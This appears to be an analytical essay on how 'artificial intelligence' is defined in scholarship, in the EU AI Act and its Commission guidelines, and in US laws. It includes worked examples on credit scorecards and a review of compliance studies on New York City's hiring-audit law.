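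Wood and colleagues could not avoid the term entirely, because they had to say which systems their survey covered. They borrowed a legal definition from the philosopher Luciano Floridi, under which an AI system produces outputs for goals that people set, learns from data, improves its own behaviour and influences people and environments. Read strictly, this definition excludes a chess program with a fixed formula, yet they also treat older rule-based programs as a kind of AI. A writer discussing a whole group of systems needs a name for it, and a new name would have the same unclear boundaries.

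### Keeping the word and explaining its limits

Simon Willison tried more precise terms, such as "large language model", before he went back to "AI". He found that most readers didn't know what a large language model was, so he had to begin every article by explaining it. Once models could handle images, people also began to write about "large multimodal models", which would have needed another explanation. He also thinks that objecting to the word "AI" distracts from the faults of actual systems, because it leads to an argument about what intelligence is.

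Instead, he suggests using "AI" and telling people that today's systems are not artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that at least equals human intelligence. He wants readers to stop expecting the all-knowing computers of science fiction.

The phrase "not AGI" has become less useful since he proposed it. In January 2024 he thought nobody could seriously dispute that ChatGPT was not AGI. The phrase is much harder to use as a simple reassurance about models that settle open problems in mathematics. It was never much help with narrow tools, because a judge who knows that COMPAS is not AGI still doesn't know how often it is wrong.

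Willison can explain a system's limits because he wants his readers to know them, but an advertiser may not want that. If Lefkowitz is right that many marketers choose "AI" because laypeople misunderstand it, those marketers have no reason to correct the misunderstanding. *Thoughts on “It’s OK to call it Artificial Intelligence”*, a reply to Willison's post, adds that people grew up learning what to expect of AI from science fiction. A writer has to overcome these expectations each time.

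In his follow-up post two days later, Willison accepted that there are many good arguments against the term, but he still preferred to spend his time helping people understand the technology rather than persuading them to rename it. That is a reasonable choice about his own effort, but it doesn't excuse a company that uses the term without explaining the technology.

Willison also appeals to settled usage. Academics have called the field AI since 1956 and have named laboratories and journals after it. A new name would make the older literature harder to find and confuse people who know the old one. *AI is not AI is not AI* adds that scientists keep using many inaccurate names. For example, Hubble's constant, which describes how fast the universe is expanding, isn't constant.

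The usage was less settled than this argument suggests. Willison himself recalls that, only five to ten years before he wrote, people who built such systems tended to avoid the term "AI". If the term has partly been a brand, as Thomas Haigh argues, its meaning can easily change again.

The name "Hubble's constant" is inaccurate but does little harm, because the astronomers who use it know that the value changes over time, and no one uses the name to sell them anything. Buyers of products labelled "artificial intelligence" may not know when the label is inaccurate. Settled usage is therefore a good reason to keep "AI" as the name of the research field and its literature, but a weaker reason to let sellers put it on any product they like.

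### Could a narrower word help makers avoid scrutiny?

Restricting the term to highly capable systems could shield weak tools from scrutiny, although their weakness can cause serious harm. Journalists, auditors and lawmakers who worry about AI look for products with that name, and the makers of weak tools could say that the rules and the criticism were meant for someone else.

The company with the tenant score, for example, advertises AI to landlords, but when an inspector asks about its safeguards, it replies that the product is only ordinary statistics. Both descriptions are accurate, but under a restricted use of "AI", the inspector would have to accept the second. This is a practical concern for lawmakers because the European Union's AI Act, for instance, excludes some simpler software from its definition.

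This is a good argument against writing a high standard of intelligence into a law about harmful software, but a weaker one about ordinary speech. The researchers who tested Epic's sepsis model didn't need to call it AI to discover how many patients it missed. Bender wants rigorous testing of systems sold as AI and of machine-learning systems sold under other names. Someone can hold that view and still think neither kind should be called intelligent.

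More specific names can even make scrutiny easier. If an account names ID.me and Rekognition instead of saying that a state "uses AI" to check benefit claims, a reporter knows which contracts to request. Tucker's rule about admitting what outsiders can't find out also draws attention to a company's secrecy.

Using the term "AI" broadly doesn't guarantee scrutiny, because people can also use it to avoid responsibility. Bender draws on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who described in 1996 how computers make it harder to hold anyone responsible. Many people contribute to a system, software licences reject liability, people treat bugs as normal, and they can easily blame the computer. Describing the software as intelligent adds to this problem, because it suggests the software made the decision.

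In an extreme case, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced in September 2025 that a chatbot named Diella would count as a cabinet minister and decide who won public contracts. The stated aim was to prevent corruption, but calling Diella a minister doesn't change who is responsible for the contracts. Bender argues that if awarding contracts is a mechanical process, the government could simply automate it. She thinks it far more likely that the job requires judgment, in which case the officials are avoiding a duty that voters gave them.

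A company can benefit from calling its product AI when it talks to customers and avoiding the word when it talks to inspectors. Inspectors can reduce this advantage by holding the company to its advertising. If it told landlords that its AI could identify bad tenants, it should have evidence for that claim. Lawmakers can reduce the advantage further by basing a company's duties on what its product is used for. A rule about any score that a landlord uses to reject a tenant would cover a logistic regression whether or not anyone called it AI.

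## The European Union's legal definition

The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, bases most of a company's duties on what its product is for. For example, it lists scoring people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use. But these duties apply only to an "AI system", so a bank can avoid them if its scoring method doesn't meet the Act's definition of that term. Many banks use logistic regression, and banks, regulators and campaigners have disagreed since 2021 about whether it counts as an AI system.

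### From the OECD's wording to the AI Act

Much of the wording comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, which adopted principles for AI in May 2019. The OECD's definition covered any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments, for objectives that people set. It didn't restrict how the system works, so read literally, it included a household thermostat, which decides when to heat a room.

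The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, used similar wording about outputs in its 2021 draft, but counted software as AI only if its developers had used a technique listed in an annex (reproduced in *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)*, 2021). The annex, *Artificial Intelligence Techniques and Approaches*, listed machine learning; logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems; and statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, search and optimisation. In slides presenting the draft, Scalzo explained that the Commission wanted to cover all AI, including older symbolic AI, and that the list would give companies legal certainty.

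The list clearly covered both logistic regression, which is a statistical approach, and minimax, which is a search method. The European Central Bank (2021), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, pointed out that an ordinary scorecard using logistic regression would have to meet the same requirements as any other high-risk AI. It asked lawmakers to exempt such scorecards from the high-risk category when people supervised them and their effect on applicants was minor.

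Other critics objected that the list would cover much conventional software, according to *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin and Naeven, 2026). The Council, where national governments negotiate EU laws, then removed the annex. Its compromise draft instead described the techniques in recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before a law's articles. The draft still named logistic regression as a form of machine learning, but the final Act no longer mentions logistic regression.

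The OECD revised its definition in 2023, partly to match the laws that the EU and others were preparing. It added "content" to the list of outputs to make clear that generative AI was included. It also allowed for implicit objectives, because nobody programs all of a chatbot's aims directly. Under the revised definition, an AI system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" instead of simply making predictions. Article 3(1) of the AI Act adopts this definition almost word for word.

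The OECD explains the word "infers" broadly. A system infers how to generate an output when it runs its input through a model and computes a result, as an image-recognition network does when it turns pixels into a label. By that definition, a credit-scoring formula would infer something every time a clerk typed in an applicant's missed payments. The Commission later interpreted the same words as referring to how people build the system, which makes them much harder to satisfy.

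### Seven elements and a thermostat

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide Article 3(1) into seven elements. A digital thermostat shows how little most of them exclude:

| Element of the definition | Does a digital thermostat meet it? |
|---|---|
| It is machine-based | Yes |
| It operates with some autonomy | Yes, it switches the heating without help |
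| It may adapt after deployment | It doesn't adapt, but "may" makes this optional |
| It has explicit or implicit objectives | Yes, the temperature on the dial |
| It infers from its input how to generate outputs | No |
| Its outputs are things like predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | Yes, it decides when to heat |
| Its outputs can influence a physical or virtual environment | Yes, the room gets warmer |

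The thermostat meets every requirement except inference. The autonomy requirement is easy to meet, because the Commission accepts a system even if someone types in every input, as long as the system then produces the output by itself. Nearly all useful software also has an objective and influences something. The Commission therefore calls the capability to infer an "indispensable condition" that separates AI from other systems.

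Recital 12 of the Act describes inference as an AI system's ability to "derive models or algorithms, or both, from inputs or data". The techniques that make this possible are machine learning and "logic- and knowledge-based approaches", which work from knowledge people have encoded. The recital excludes systems that rely on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations".

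These two parts of the recital are hard to reconcile, because the knowledge in an expert system usually consists of rules that people wrote. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) gives the example of a system that decides asylum cases by applying human-defined rules. It concludes that this system is not AI because the software doesn't infer how to decide, but notes that the recital names logic-based approaches as AI. The same software could be described as applying human-defined rules or as using a logic-based approach.

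None of the seven elements excludes a tool for being narrow, assistive or unreliable. A system that does one job qualifies, and so does one that only makes recommendations. Article 3(18) defines "performance" as an AI system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, which implies that a system can perform badly and still be AI. The Act requires developers of high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, but this duty applies only to systems that already count as AI. A legal research assistant that invents cases is therefore still an AI system under the Act.

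### Chess programs and medical expert systems

The Commission published a draft of its guidelines in February 2025 and formally adopted them on July 29. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Still, a company that wants to know whether its product is AI will probably consult the guidelines first.

Some of the Commission's exclusions are easy to accept. Paragraphs 46 and 47 leave out ordinary spreadsheets, databases that sort and filter records, and dashboards that show sales figures without recommending anything. This addresses the worry about spreadsheet formulas raised in New York.

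Paragraph 48 is harder to defend. It excludes "classical heuristics" from the definition, and its example is a chess program that uses minimax and a scoring formula. The Commission reasons that such a program applies predefined rules and can assess positions without first learning from data. But according to paragraph 39, some AI systems don't learn from data either. They use knowledge that experts have encoded. The Commission's list of the techniques involved includes "search and optimisation methods", and minimax is a search method.

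An expert system and a minimax chess program both combine rules that people supplied and reach results that those people may not have foreseen. Nobody wrote down the expert system's conclusions or the chess program's moves, so the claim that the chess program only follows instructions doesn't justify paragraph 48's distinction between them. The legal blog Data Protection Report, which examined the draft, found no clear reason for treating the two differently.

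The treatment of medical software has a similar problem. Paragraph 39 calls early expert systems for medical diagnosis a "prominent example" of AI, which presumably includes Mycin, the 1970s program for blood infections. Yet paragraph 55 describes "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" as unable to handle the complexity that a self-driving car deals with. The word "certain" keeps the two passages from strictly contradicting each other. But Mycin couldn't have handled that complexity either, and the Commission doesn't explain how a manufacturer should tell an expert system that is AI from one that isn't.

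### Is a credit score AI?

The sentence in paragraph 42 that matters most to banks excludes software that improves mathematical optimisation, including software that speeds up or approximates long-established methods such as linear and logistic regression. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition of AI system*, reported that the Commission had excluded logistic regression at the request of the financial sector, particularly banks.

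Read closely, the sentence excludes the software that speeds up a regression, not the regression itself. A bank's credit score is the result of a regression and doesn't speed one up.

It is also unclear why optimisation should make a difference. To fit a logistic regression, a computer searches for the weights that give the smallest total penalty over past borrowers. A common penalty is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to what happened. If the model put a borrower's risk of default at 20 percent and the borrower repaid, the penalty is −ln(0.8), or about 0.22. If the borrower defaulted, it is −ln(0.2), or about 1.61. Developers train language models by reducing the same kind of penalty, based on the probability the model gave to the token that came next. As Poretschkin and Naeven point out, fitting any machine-learning model is an optimisation problem, so optimisation can't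 be what sets regression apart.

In *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), the Irish Council for Civil Liberties made three objections to the draft. Its first was that logistic regression is AI when it helps to decide something about a person. Paragraph 45 distinguishes between improving a system's computational performance and adjusting its "decision making models", and only improving performance is a ground for exclusion. A regression that decides who is eligible for benefits belongs in the second category.

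Its second objection is that paragraph 42 contradicts the Act. The Commission writes that the excluded models have the capacity to infer but do not go beyond "basic data processing". According to recital 12, however, the capacity to infer takes an AI system beyond basic data processing. This objection seems right, and Poretschkin and Naeven make it too. The Commission's document is non-binding, so it can't override the Act.

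Third, ICCL objects to the Commission's suggestion, in paragraph 42, that a system may be mere data processing if people have used it for many years. ICCL argues that a system's age should be irrelevant. The Commission's suggestion comes close to turning the AI effect into a legal rule, since a method would stop counting as AI once it became familiar. The adopted guidelines still contain all the passages ICCL quoted.

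### Two scorecards that score people alike

To see where the boundary might lie, Poretschkin and Naeven sort systems by how far data shape the formula:

| Level | What the data determine | Example | AI under the Act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, because people fix the whole formula | Hand-written rules | No |
| 1 | The numbers in a formula whose form people chose | Logistic regression | Unclear |
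| 2 | Also which of several listed options to use | Regression with automatic choice of inputs | Unclear |
| 3 | The structure of the rule itself | Decision tree | Yes |
| 4 | Also how the system represents its inputs | Language model | Yes |

They then built two credit scorecards from the same public records of 150,000 borrowers. A scorecard sorts each fact about an applicant, such as income, into a band and gives the points for that band.

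For the first scorecard, an algorithm chose the bands. It tried possible cut-off points and kept the one that best separated the borrowers who defaulted from the rest. It measured the separation with entropy, which is 1 bit for a group split evenly between the two kinds of borrower and 0 for a group with only one kind. Suppose that five of ten borrowers defaulted, so the entropy is 1. A cut at a monthly income of 3,000 leaves four defaulters among the five poorer borrowers and one among the five richer ones, and the average entropy falls to 0.72. A cut at 5,000 leaves half of each group in default, so the entropy stays at 1 and the algorithm keeps the cut at 3,000. It then looks for further cuts within each group. Another automatic procedure chose which facts to include.

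For the second scorecard, the researchers set the bands and chose the facts themselves, with the help of statistical tables. They used logistic regression to work out the points for both scorecards.

| | Algorithm chose the bands | People chose the bands |
|---|---|---|
| Points for no payments 30–59 days late | 8 | 8 |
| Points for one such payment | −13 | −14 |
| Points for two or more | −28 | −29 |
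| AUC on borrowers kept for testing | 0.852 | 0.850 |
| Level | 3 | 1 |

The two scorecards ranked borrowers almost equally well and gave nearly identical points for late payments. On Poretschkin and Naeven's reading, the first is AI, but the second may not be. Someone who is refused a loan has the same interest in an accurate decision whichever scorecard the lender uses.

A bank could also change a scorecard's status without changing much else. Poretschkin and Naeven think the first scorecard would stay at level 3 if an employee merged two similar bands. But if the bank's staff replaced the algorithm's bands with their own, the scorecard would lose its capability to infer. A bank that wanted to avoid the Act would have a reason to redraw the bands by hand, even if this made the score slightly worse.

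This analysis assumes, though the Act doesn't say so, that the most data-driven step determines the level of the whole system. Poretschkin and Naeven also say that their levels can't show where the legal threshold is. But they make a good case for examining every step that produced a score, because both scorecards look like plain logistic regression in their final step.

### The case for leaving regression out

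The European Central Bank (2026) returned to the subject in March and asked lawmakers to state expressly that linear and logistic regression are not high-risk AI when banks use them for credit scoring. Anyone can explain such a model through a small, stable set of numbers, so it is not the "black box" the strictest rules were written for. Banks have long used these models under close supervision, and extra paperwork would cost money without making them much safer. The central bank made an exception for regressions that form part of a more complex AI system, an exception that might cover the first of the two scorecards.

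This request went further than the 2021 request, which applied only when the effect on applicants was minor. Industry groups had made the same argument in the meantime, and the European Banking Federation's *Joint Industry Statement on AI Definition* (2024) cited the central bank in support.

Some of this is persuasive. A bank can print the points for every band on one page, and a court can read them. Companies also need to know in advance which rules apply to them, especially when fines for breaking the high-risk rules can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover. The law firm Linklaters found that the guidelines give businesses at least some assurance that the Act isn't aimed at many kinds of traditional computing. Without any exclusions, a shop that predicts next week's sales from an average would need legal advice on whether it was using AI.

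The argument that banks are already supervised is weaker. Banking supervisors mainly check whether a bank is safe and sound, not whether it treats applicants fairly. The European Central Bank concedes in the same opinion that banking supervisors generally "will not or cannot" check compliance with the AI Act. A readable formula can also be unfair or wrong. The algorithm that assigned British school grades in 2020 used old statistical methods, and a lender's records leave out the people it refused, however simple its model is.

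Legal certainty would be a reason for a clear exclusion, but paragraph 42 doesn't provide one. More than a year after the draft appeared, the central bank was still asking for clarification and suggested that paragraph as one place for it.

### How a bad score might escape

The guidelines bring performance into the definition in paragraph 49, which excludes every system "whose performance can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule", even if it technically uses machine learning. The Commission gives the examples of a program that predicts a share price will equal its historical average and another that predicts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. Analysts use such rules as a baseline to judge whether a more advanced model is worth having.

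Read literally, though, the paragraph could also exclude an elaborate risk score that does no better than a simple rule. This is an inference from the wording, and the Commission gives no such example. Suppose two companies sell risk scores for the same high-risk use. One score is much more accurate than any simple rule. The other uses over a hundred inputs but, like COMPAS in the American tests, only matches a rule based on two facts. The first company would have to meet the Act's requirements. The second could claim that its product isn't AI, but it would have to meet the same requirements if it made the score more accurate than a simple rule.

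Much depends on what "basic" means. A logistic regression with two inputs is simple, but it's more than an average, and most scores that anyone would pay for predict better than an average. The Commission doesn't specify a measure of performance either, which matters because a score can match a trivial rule in overall accuracy and still rank people by risk better.

A court would probably reject the company's argument. The Commission warns against applying the definition mechanically, and the Act exists to protect people's health, safety and rights. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, lists "poor robustness or accuracy" among the risks that the high-risk rules address, so it would be odd if a score were exempt from those rules because it was inaccurate.

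A law that reserved the name "AI" for reliable tools would leave far more tools uncovered than paragraph 49, which can exclude only tools that are no better than a very simple rule.

### The six systems under three texts

The answers for the six systems changed as the wording did:

| System | OECD, 2019 | Commission draft, 2021 | AI Act, read with the guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes, read literally | No | No, people wrote its rule |
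| Minimax chess program | Yes | Yes, as a search method | No under paragraph 48, despite paragraph 39 |
| Credit score using logistic regression | Yes | Yes, as a statistical approach | Disputed |
| ELIZA | Arguably | Doubtful | Probably not |
| Research assistant | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Proof-finding agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |

ELIZA is probably not AI under this definition, because Weizenbaum wrote all its rules and they contain hardly any knowledge about language or anything else. Paragraph 39 makes this less certain. It includes older language programs that rely on grammatical knowledge, and it lists "matching" among the operations by which a knowledge-based system can reason, and ELIZA does little except match keywords.

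The two systems built on language models are easy to classify because the Commission names models that predict the next token as an example of machine learning. Their classification doesn't depend on whether they understand anything. The older systems were most predictable to classify under the 2021 draft, though that draft also included a lot of software that few people would call intelligent.

### What follows from being an AI system

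For most products, meeting the definition has few consequences. According to the Commission, the Act imposes no requirements on the "vast majority" of AI systems. The Act bans a few practices, regulates high-risk uses, and requires transparency about certain other systems, such as those that generate synthetic images or text. Separate rules apply to general-purpose models. Excluding a chess program from the definition would therefore change little, since playing a game is not a high-risk use.

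The Act also exempts some systems that are clearly AI. It doesn't apply to AI developed and used solely for scientific research, so a proof-finding agent built only for mathematicians could be an AI system but be subject to none of the Act's obligations. A general-purpose chatbot that also proves theorems wouldn't qualify for this exemption.

Data Protection Report therefore advises companies to set aside products that are obviously not AI, such as word processors, and then ask whether the Act bans or regulates what the product does. It is worth examining whether the product is technically AI only if the answer is yes. According to the blog, even this may be a waste of effort for a banned practice, because the practice is likely to cause trouble under other laws as well.

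The definition matters most for products such as credit scores, which have a high-risk use but rely on techniques that may not count as AI. Lawmakers did not settle this question in the Digital Omnibus, the first set of formal amendments to the Act, which came into force on July 27, 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows no change to Article 3(1), and the amendments don't add the exemption for regression that the European Central Bank had requested.

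A new annex sorts AI systems into types, so that the organisations that certify them can state which types they are competent to assess. One of its codes covers expert systems and "AI systems based on search and optimisation". The annex doesn't define AI or mention chess, but it is part of the law, and it classes at least some search programs as AI systems. That makes a broad reading of paragraph 48 harder to defend.

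Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes the Commission's newer draft guidelines. They cover which systems are high-risk and which must meet the transparency rules, which are separate questions from what counts as an AI system.

Amendments by the European Parliament and Council postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as credit scoring from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their makers significantly change the design, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private bank that has used the same logistic regression for years may therefore be able to keep using it without meeting the high-risk requirements, even if a court decides that it is AI.

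## United States law: defining AI, decisions or claims

The United States has no general law like the AI Act. Whether an American bank's logistic regression is legally AI depends on the statute, and often the question doesn't come up. Some laws define AI, while others define a kind of decision and cover software that helps make it. Government lawyers also use ordinary laws against fraud and misleading advertising to punish false claims about AI.

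Lawmakers often copy an existing definition into a bill with a very different purpose. Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time* (2026), a handbook for people who draft laws, therefore groups definitions by the earlier text they derive from. Garcia and Tursman, who wrote its general chapters, find that nearly all the definitions derive from four texts.

### A definition written for the Pentagon

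One of those texts is the defence authorisation act that Congress passed in 2018. Section 238(g) says that "artificial intelligence" includes:

- a system that works in unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight, or that learns from experience
- a system that solves tasks requiring human-like abilities such as perception, planning or communication
- a system designed to think or act like a human
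- a set of techniques, such as machine learning, designed to approximate a cognitive task
- a system designed to act rationally

A system has to fit only one of these descriptions. Several of them closely follow Russell and Norvig's four types of definition, and three depend on what someone designed the system to do. A program designed to act like a human qualifies even if it does so badly. ELIZA, which failed almost every scholarly definition, arguably fits that description.

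Dalton, in *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act*, explains that the definition served mainly administrative purposes. The Pentagon wanted a shared vocabulary for planning and buying AI, a senior official to oversee it, and a justification for spending billions of dollars on it. A broad definition suits these purposes because wrongly excluding a project could do more harm than wrongly including one. But it also gives officials a reason to call conventional software AI when they want money for it. Dalton thinks the description of techniques is vague enough to include basic statistical models, and warns that the definition works poorly when lawmakers borrow it for regulation.

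Congress wrote another definition in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which coordinates research across the government. The definition, now in the U.S. Code (2024), follows the OECD's 2019 wording but adds that an AI system perceives an environment, turns its perceptions into models by automated analysis, and uses the models to work out options. Custis, Walker and colleagues, in *Lineage Entries*, welcome the removal of comparisons with humans. They also note that the text predates ChatGPT and doesn't mention generating content, though it can be read to cover chatbots.

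The 2020 definition didn't replace the one from 2018. Presidents Biden and Trump used the newer text in six executive orders, but federal agencies still apply the older one when they report their own use of AI. Walker considers this a mistake. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees the agencies for the White House, told them how to interpret the 2018 text. OMB excluded systems that only follow rules written by people, but said that no system is "too simple" to qualify, whatever the type of model or amount of data.

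| System | 2018 act, read literally | 2018 act, as OMB interprets it | 2020 act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Arguably | No | Probably not |
| Minimax chess program | Yes, it plans | No, people wrote its rules | Doubtful |
| Credit score using logistic regression | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ELIZA | Arguably, it imitates a person | No | Probably not |
| Research assistant | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Proof-finding agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |

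OMB and the European Commission both exclude the chess program, but they treat simple statistics differently. The Commission suggests that a well-established or basic method may not count as AI, while OMB does not exclude a system for being simple. OMB's rule is much easier to apply to a regression that helps decide who gets a government loan. It also prevents an agency from avoiding scrutiny by choosing a cruder model.

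### Counting the government's AI

Outside the Pentagon, the main practical use of the 2018 definition is in compiling an annual list of the AI that federal agencies use. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counts 3,611 uses, up 105 percent from 1,757 in 2024. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* reports about the same total for 2025 but a rise of only 69 percent. That implies roughly 2,140 uses in 2024, so the two reports probably relied on different versions of that year's list.

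Even an agreed figure would be hard to interpret, because agencies report their own uses and Brookings notes that some offices are unsure what to include. In its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), OMB told agencies to include a use when in doubt. Some of the growth may come from fuller reporting, or from officials applying the label to software they already had.

The boundary is awkward for route-finding. A 2022 statute excludes common commercial products with AI inside them, such as map navigation, from its definition of "AI systems". Yet OMB's instructions list planning a trip with an "AI-driven map application" among 20 everyday uses of AI that agencies must report. Agencies may report these uses collectively, so they don't have to describe each phone that unlocks by face recognition.

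Some entries are wrong. GAO's *Fully Implementing Key Practices Could Help DHS Ensure Responsible Use for Cybersecurity* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, examined the two cybersecurity tools in the Department of Homeland Security's first inventory. Officials said one of them was not AI. The department reviewed entries before adding them but didn't check whether they were AI. Nextgov's *DHS inventory of AI systems for cybersecurity is ‘not accurate’* (2024) identifies the tool as Automated Scoring and Feedback, which models cyber threats.

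Two tools are too few to estimate an error rate. The department had correctly classified the other tool, which finds personal information so that staff don't share it unnecessarily. That classification doesn't show that the tool works, and officials told GAO that they had not assessed the reliability of the data used to develop it.

OMB separately requires agencies to take precautions when an AI tool's output is a "principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety. An agency must test the tool before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor its performance and offer affected people a human review. If a tool doesn't meet the requirements, the agency must stop using it unless a senior official grants a waiver. Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to put these safeguards in place.

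An agency considers any tool that meets the definition of AI, and the tool's role in decisions determines whether it needs safeguards. Human oversight doesn't automatically exempt a tool that assists with decisions. Poor performance doesn't either, because an unreliable tool still meets the definition.

### Defining the decision

The Algorithmic Accountability Act, which members of Congress first proposed in 2019, would regulate "automated decision systems". It defines such a system as a computational process that "makes a decision or facilitates human decision making", whether the process uses machine learning, statistics or another kind of data processing. The bill would therefore cover credit scores whether or not they count as AI.

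In *Lineage Entries*, Winters, Cavello and Richardson trace how later drafters changed this wording. The 2022 version covers any system, software or process that uses computation if the result "serves as a basis for a decision or judgment". Cavello, who advised one of its sponsors, accepts that this can include a spreadsheet. If a company uses a spreadsheet to decide who gets a home, the spreadsheet matters a great deal to the people the company turns away.

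The bill also excludes web hosting, data storage and other technology that doesn't influence the result. It applies only to companies above a certain size, and only to "critical decisions" about things like jobs, housing, education and health care, so using a spreadsheet to plan an office party would create no duties.

Members of Congress reintroduced the bill as the *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023* and again as the *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025*. It has not become law, but its definition has been used in other proposals. Nobody yet knows how well that definition would work against a company that wanted to avoid it.

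New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, covers hiring and promotion tools that are based on "machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence" and that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. An employer that uses one must get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of it, and notify candidates.

The city's rules define "substantially assist or replace" as relying on the tool's output alone, giving that output more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

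Suppose an employer gives a résumé score 34 percent of the weight in a hiring decision, and an interview and a work sample 33 percent each. The law covers the software that produces the score. If the employer moves one percentage point from the score to the interview, a change an applicant would hardly notice, the law no longer covers the same software, provided the score can't overrule the result.

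California's privacy agency used a different test in its rules on automated decisions, which it finalised in September 2025. Under the draft published that May, technology "substantially" replaces human decision-making when a business uses its output without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The Idaho officials who said they lacked the authority and expertise to question a benefit formula would fail this test if it applied to them.

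The table compares four ways of using the same résumé score. In these examples, the employer is large enough for the federal bill to apply, and the recruiters in the last two rows meet all of California's conditions.

| How the employer uses the score | Federal bill of 2022 | New York City's rules | California's draft of May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software rejects low scorers and nobody looks | Covered | Covered | Covered |
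| A recruiter approves the software's choices without examining them | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| A recruiter reviews everything but gives the score the most weight | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| A recruiter reviews everything and gives the interview more weight | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |

In New York and California, whether the law covers an assistive tool depends on how people use it. This is sensible in principle, because a score can do more damage when nobody questions it. But the employer holds nearly all the evidence about how its recruiters reach decisions. Winters worries that companies can escape such laws by describing their processes as less automated than they are. He says this about the 2019 bill, but the criticism applies much better to "substantially assist" than to that bill's term, "facilitates", which is hard to avoid.

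Richardson (2021) argued in *Defining and Demystifying Automated Decision Systems* that legal definitions did not adequately describe how governments use these systems. A hiring policy that states the weight of a software score as a percentage has the same weakness, because a recruiter may officially give the score little weight yet look only at the applicants the software puts at the top of the screen.

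### 391 employers and 18 audits

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues tested whether a job seeker could find the information that Local Law 144 requires. In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. After checking the results and writing to the employers, the researchers had found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, with only 11 employers publishing both.

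Of the 391 employers, 267 had openings in New York City at the time. Of those, 14 (about 5 percent) had published an audit and 12 (about 4 percent) had published a notice.

The sample doesn't represent every employer in the city. Most of the organisations had hired Cornell graduates, so professional jobs are probably overrepresented. The researchers also drew the sample from a list that included employers already known to have published an audit, which could make the rate look higher than it was.

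It is tempting to conclude that about 95 percent of employers broke the law, but the study doesn't show that. Wright and colleagues give seven possible reasons for finding nothing, and they have different legal consequences:

| Why a search might find nothing | Has the employer broken the law? |
|---|---|
| It doesn't use such a tool | No |
| It uses one but has decided that the law doesn't cover it | Not if it is right |
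| It doesn't know about the law | Yes, if the tool is covered |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using a covered tool |
| It has an audit but keeps it private | Yes, if the tool is covered |
| It sends notices by email or post | Not by doing that, but it still has to publish the audit |
| It published the documents where they are hard to find | Possibly, since the summary must be conspicuous |

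The researchers call this situation "null compliance". They could count the employers that had published something, but they couldn't tell how many were required to. Of the 26 employers that answered their emails, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but avoided using them for jobs in New York in order to comply. In that case, the absence of an audit was a sign that the law had changed the company's behaviour.

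There is also some evidence of evasion. In a companion study, auditors said that some clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish the results. Employers have a reason to withhold unfavourable results, which could help someone sue them under federal discrimination law.

The audits report an impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If 60 of 200 male applicants and 30 of 150 female applicants advance, the rates are 30 and 20 percent, and the ratio for women is 20/30, or about 0.67. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to look more closely. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have kept them private.

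An impact ratio doesn't measure reliability. Software that chose applicants at random would usually have ratios close to 1 but would be useless for finding good employees. Local Law 144 doesn't require anyone to test whether the highest scorers do the job well. It doesn't ban tools with low ratios either, although other discrimination laws still apply.

A later search found more audits but left the same uncertainty. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues searched for hundreds of hours and had found 44 reports, covering 116 audits, by November 2024. About 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies had published one, while more than 98 percent use applicant tracking software, according to an industry report the paper cites. The gap is suspicious, but it doesn't show how many companies are evading the law, because some tracking software only stores applications or sends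 reminders.

DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a December 2025 audit of the city's enforcement by the New York State Comptroller, whose auditors had better access. The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. When the auditors called the city's hotline with questions about hiring tools, 75 percent of their calls never reached the right department.

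The department relies on complaints, so misrouted calls are serious. Applicants also can't easily complain about a tool nobody has told them about. The audit is good evidence of weak enforcement and suggests that some employers broke the rules. But it can't show how many of the silent employers did, because "potential" problems at 32 companies aren't enough to tell what software the others use.

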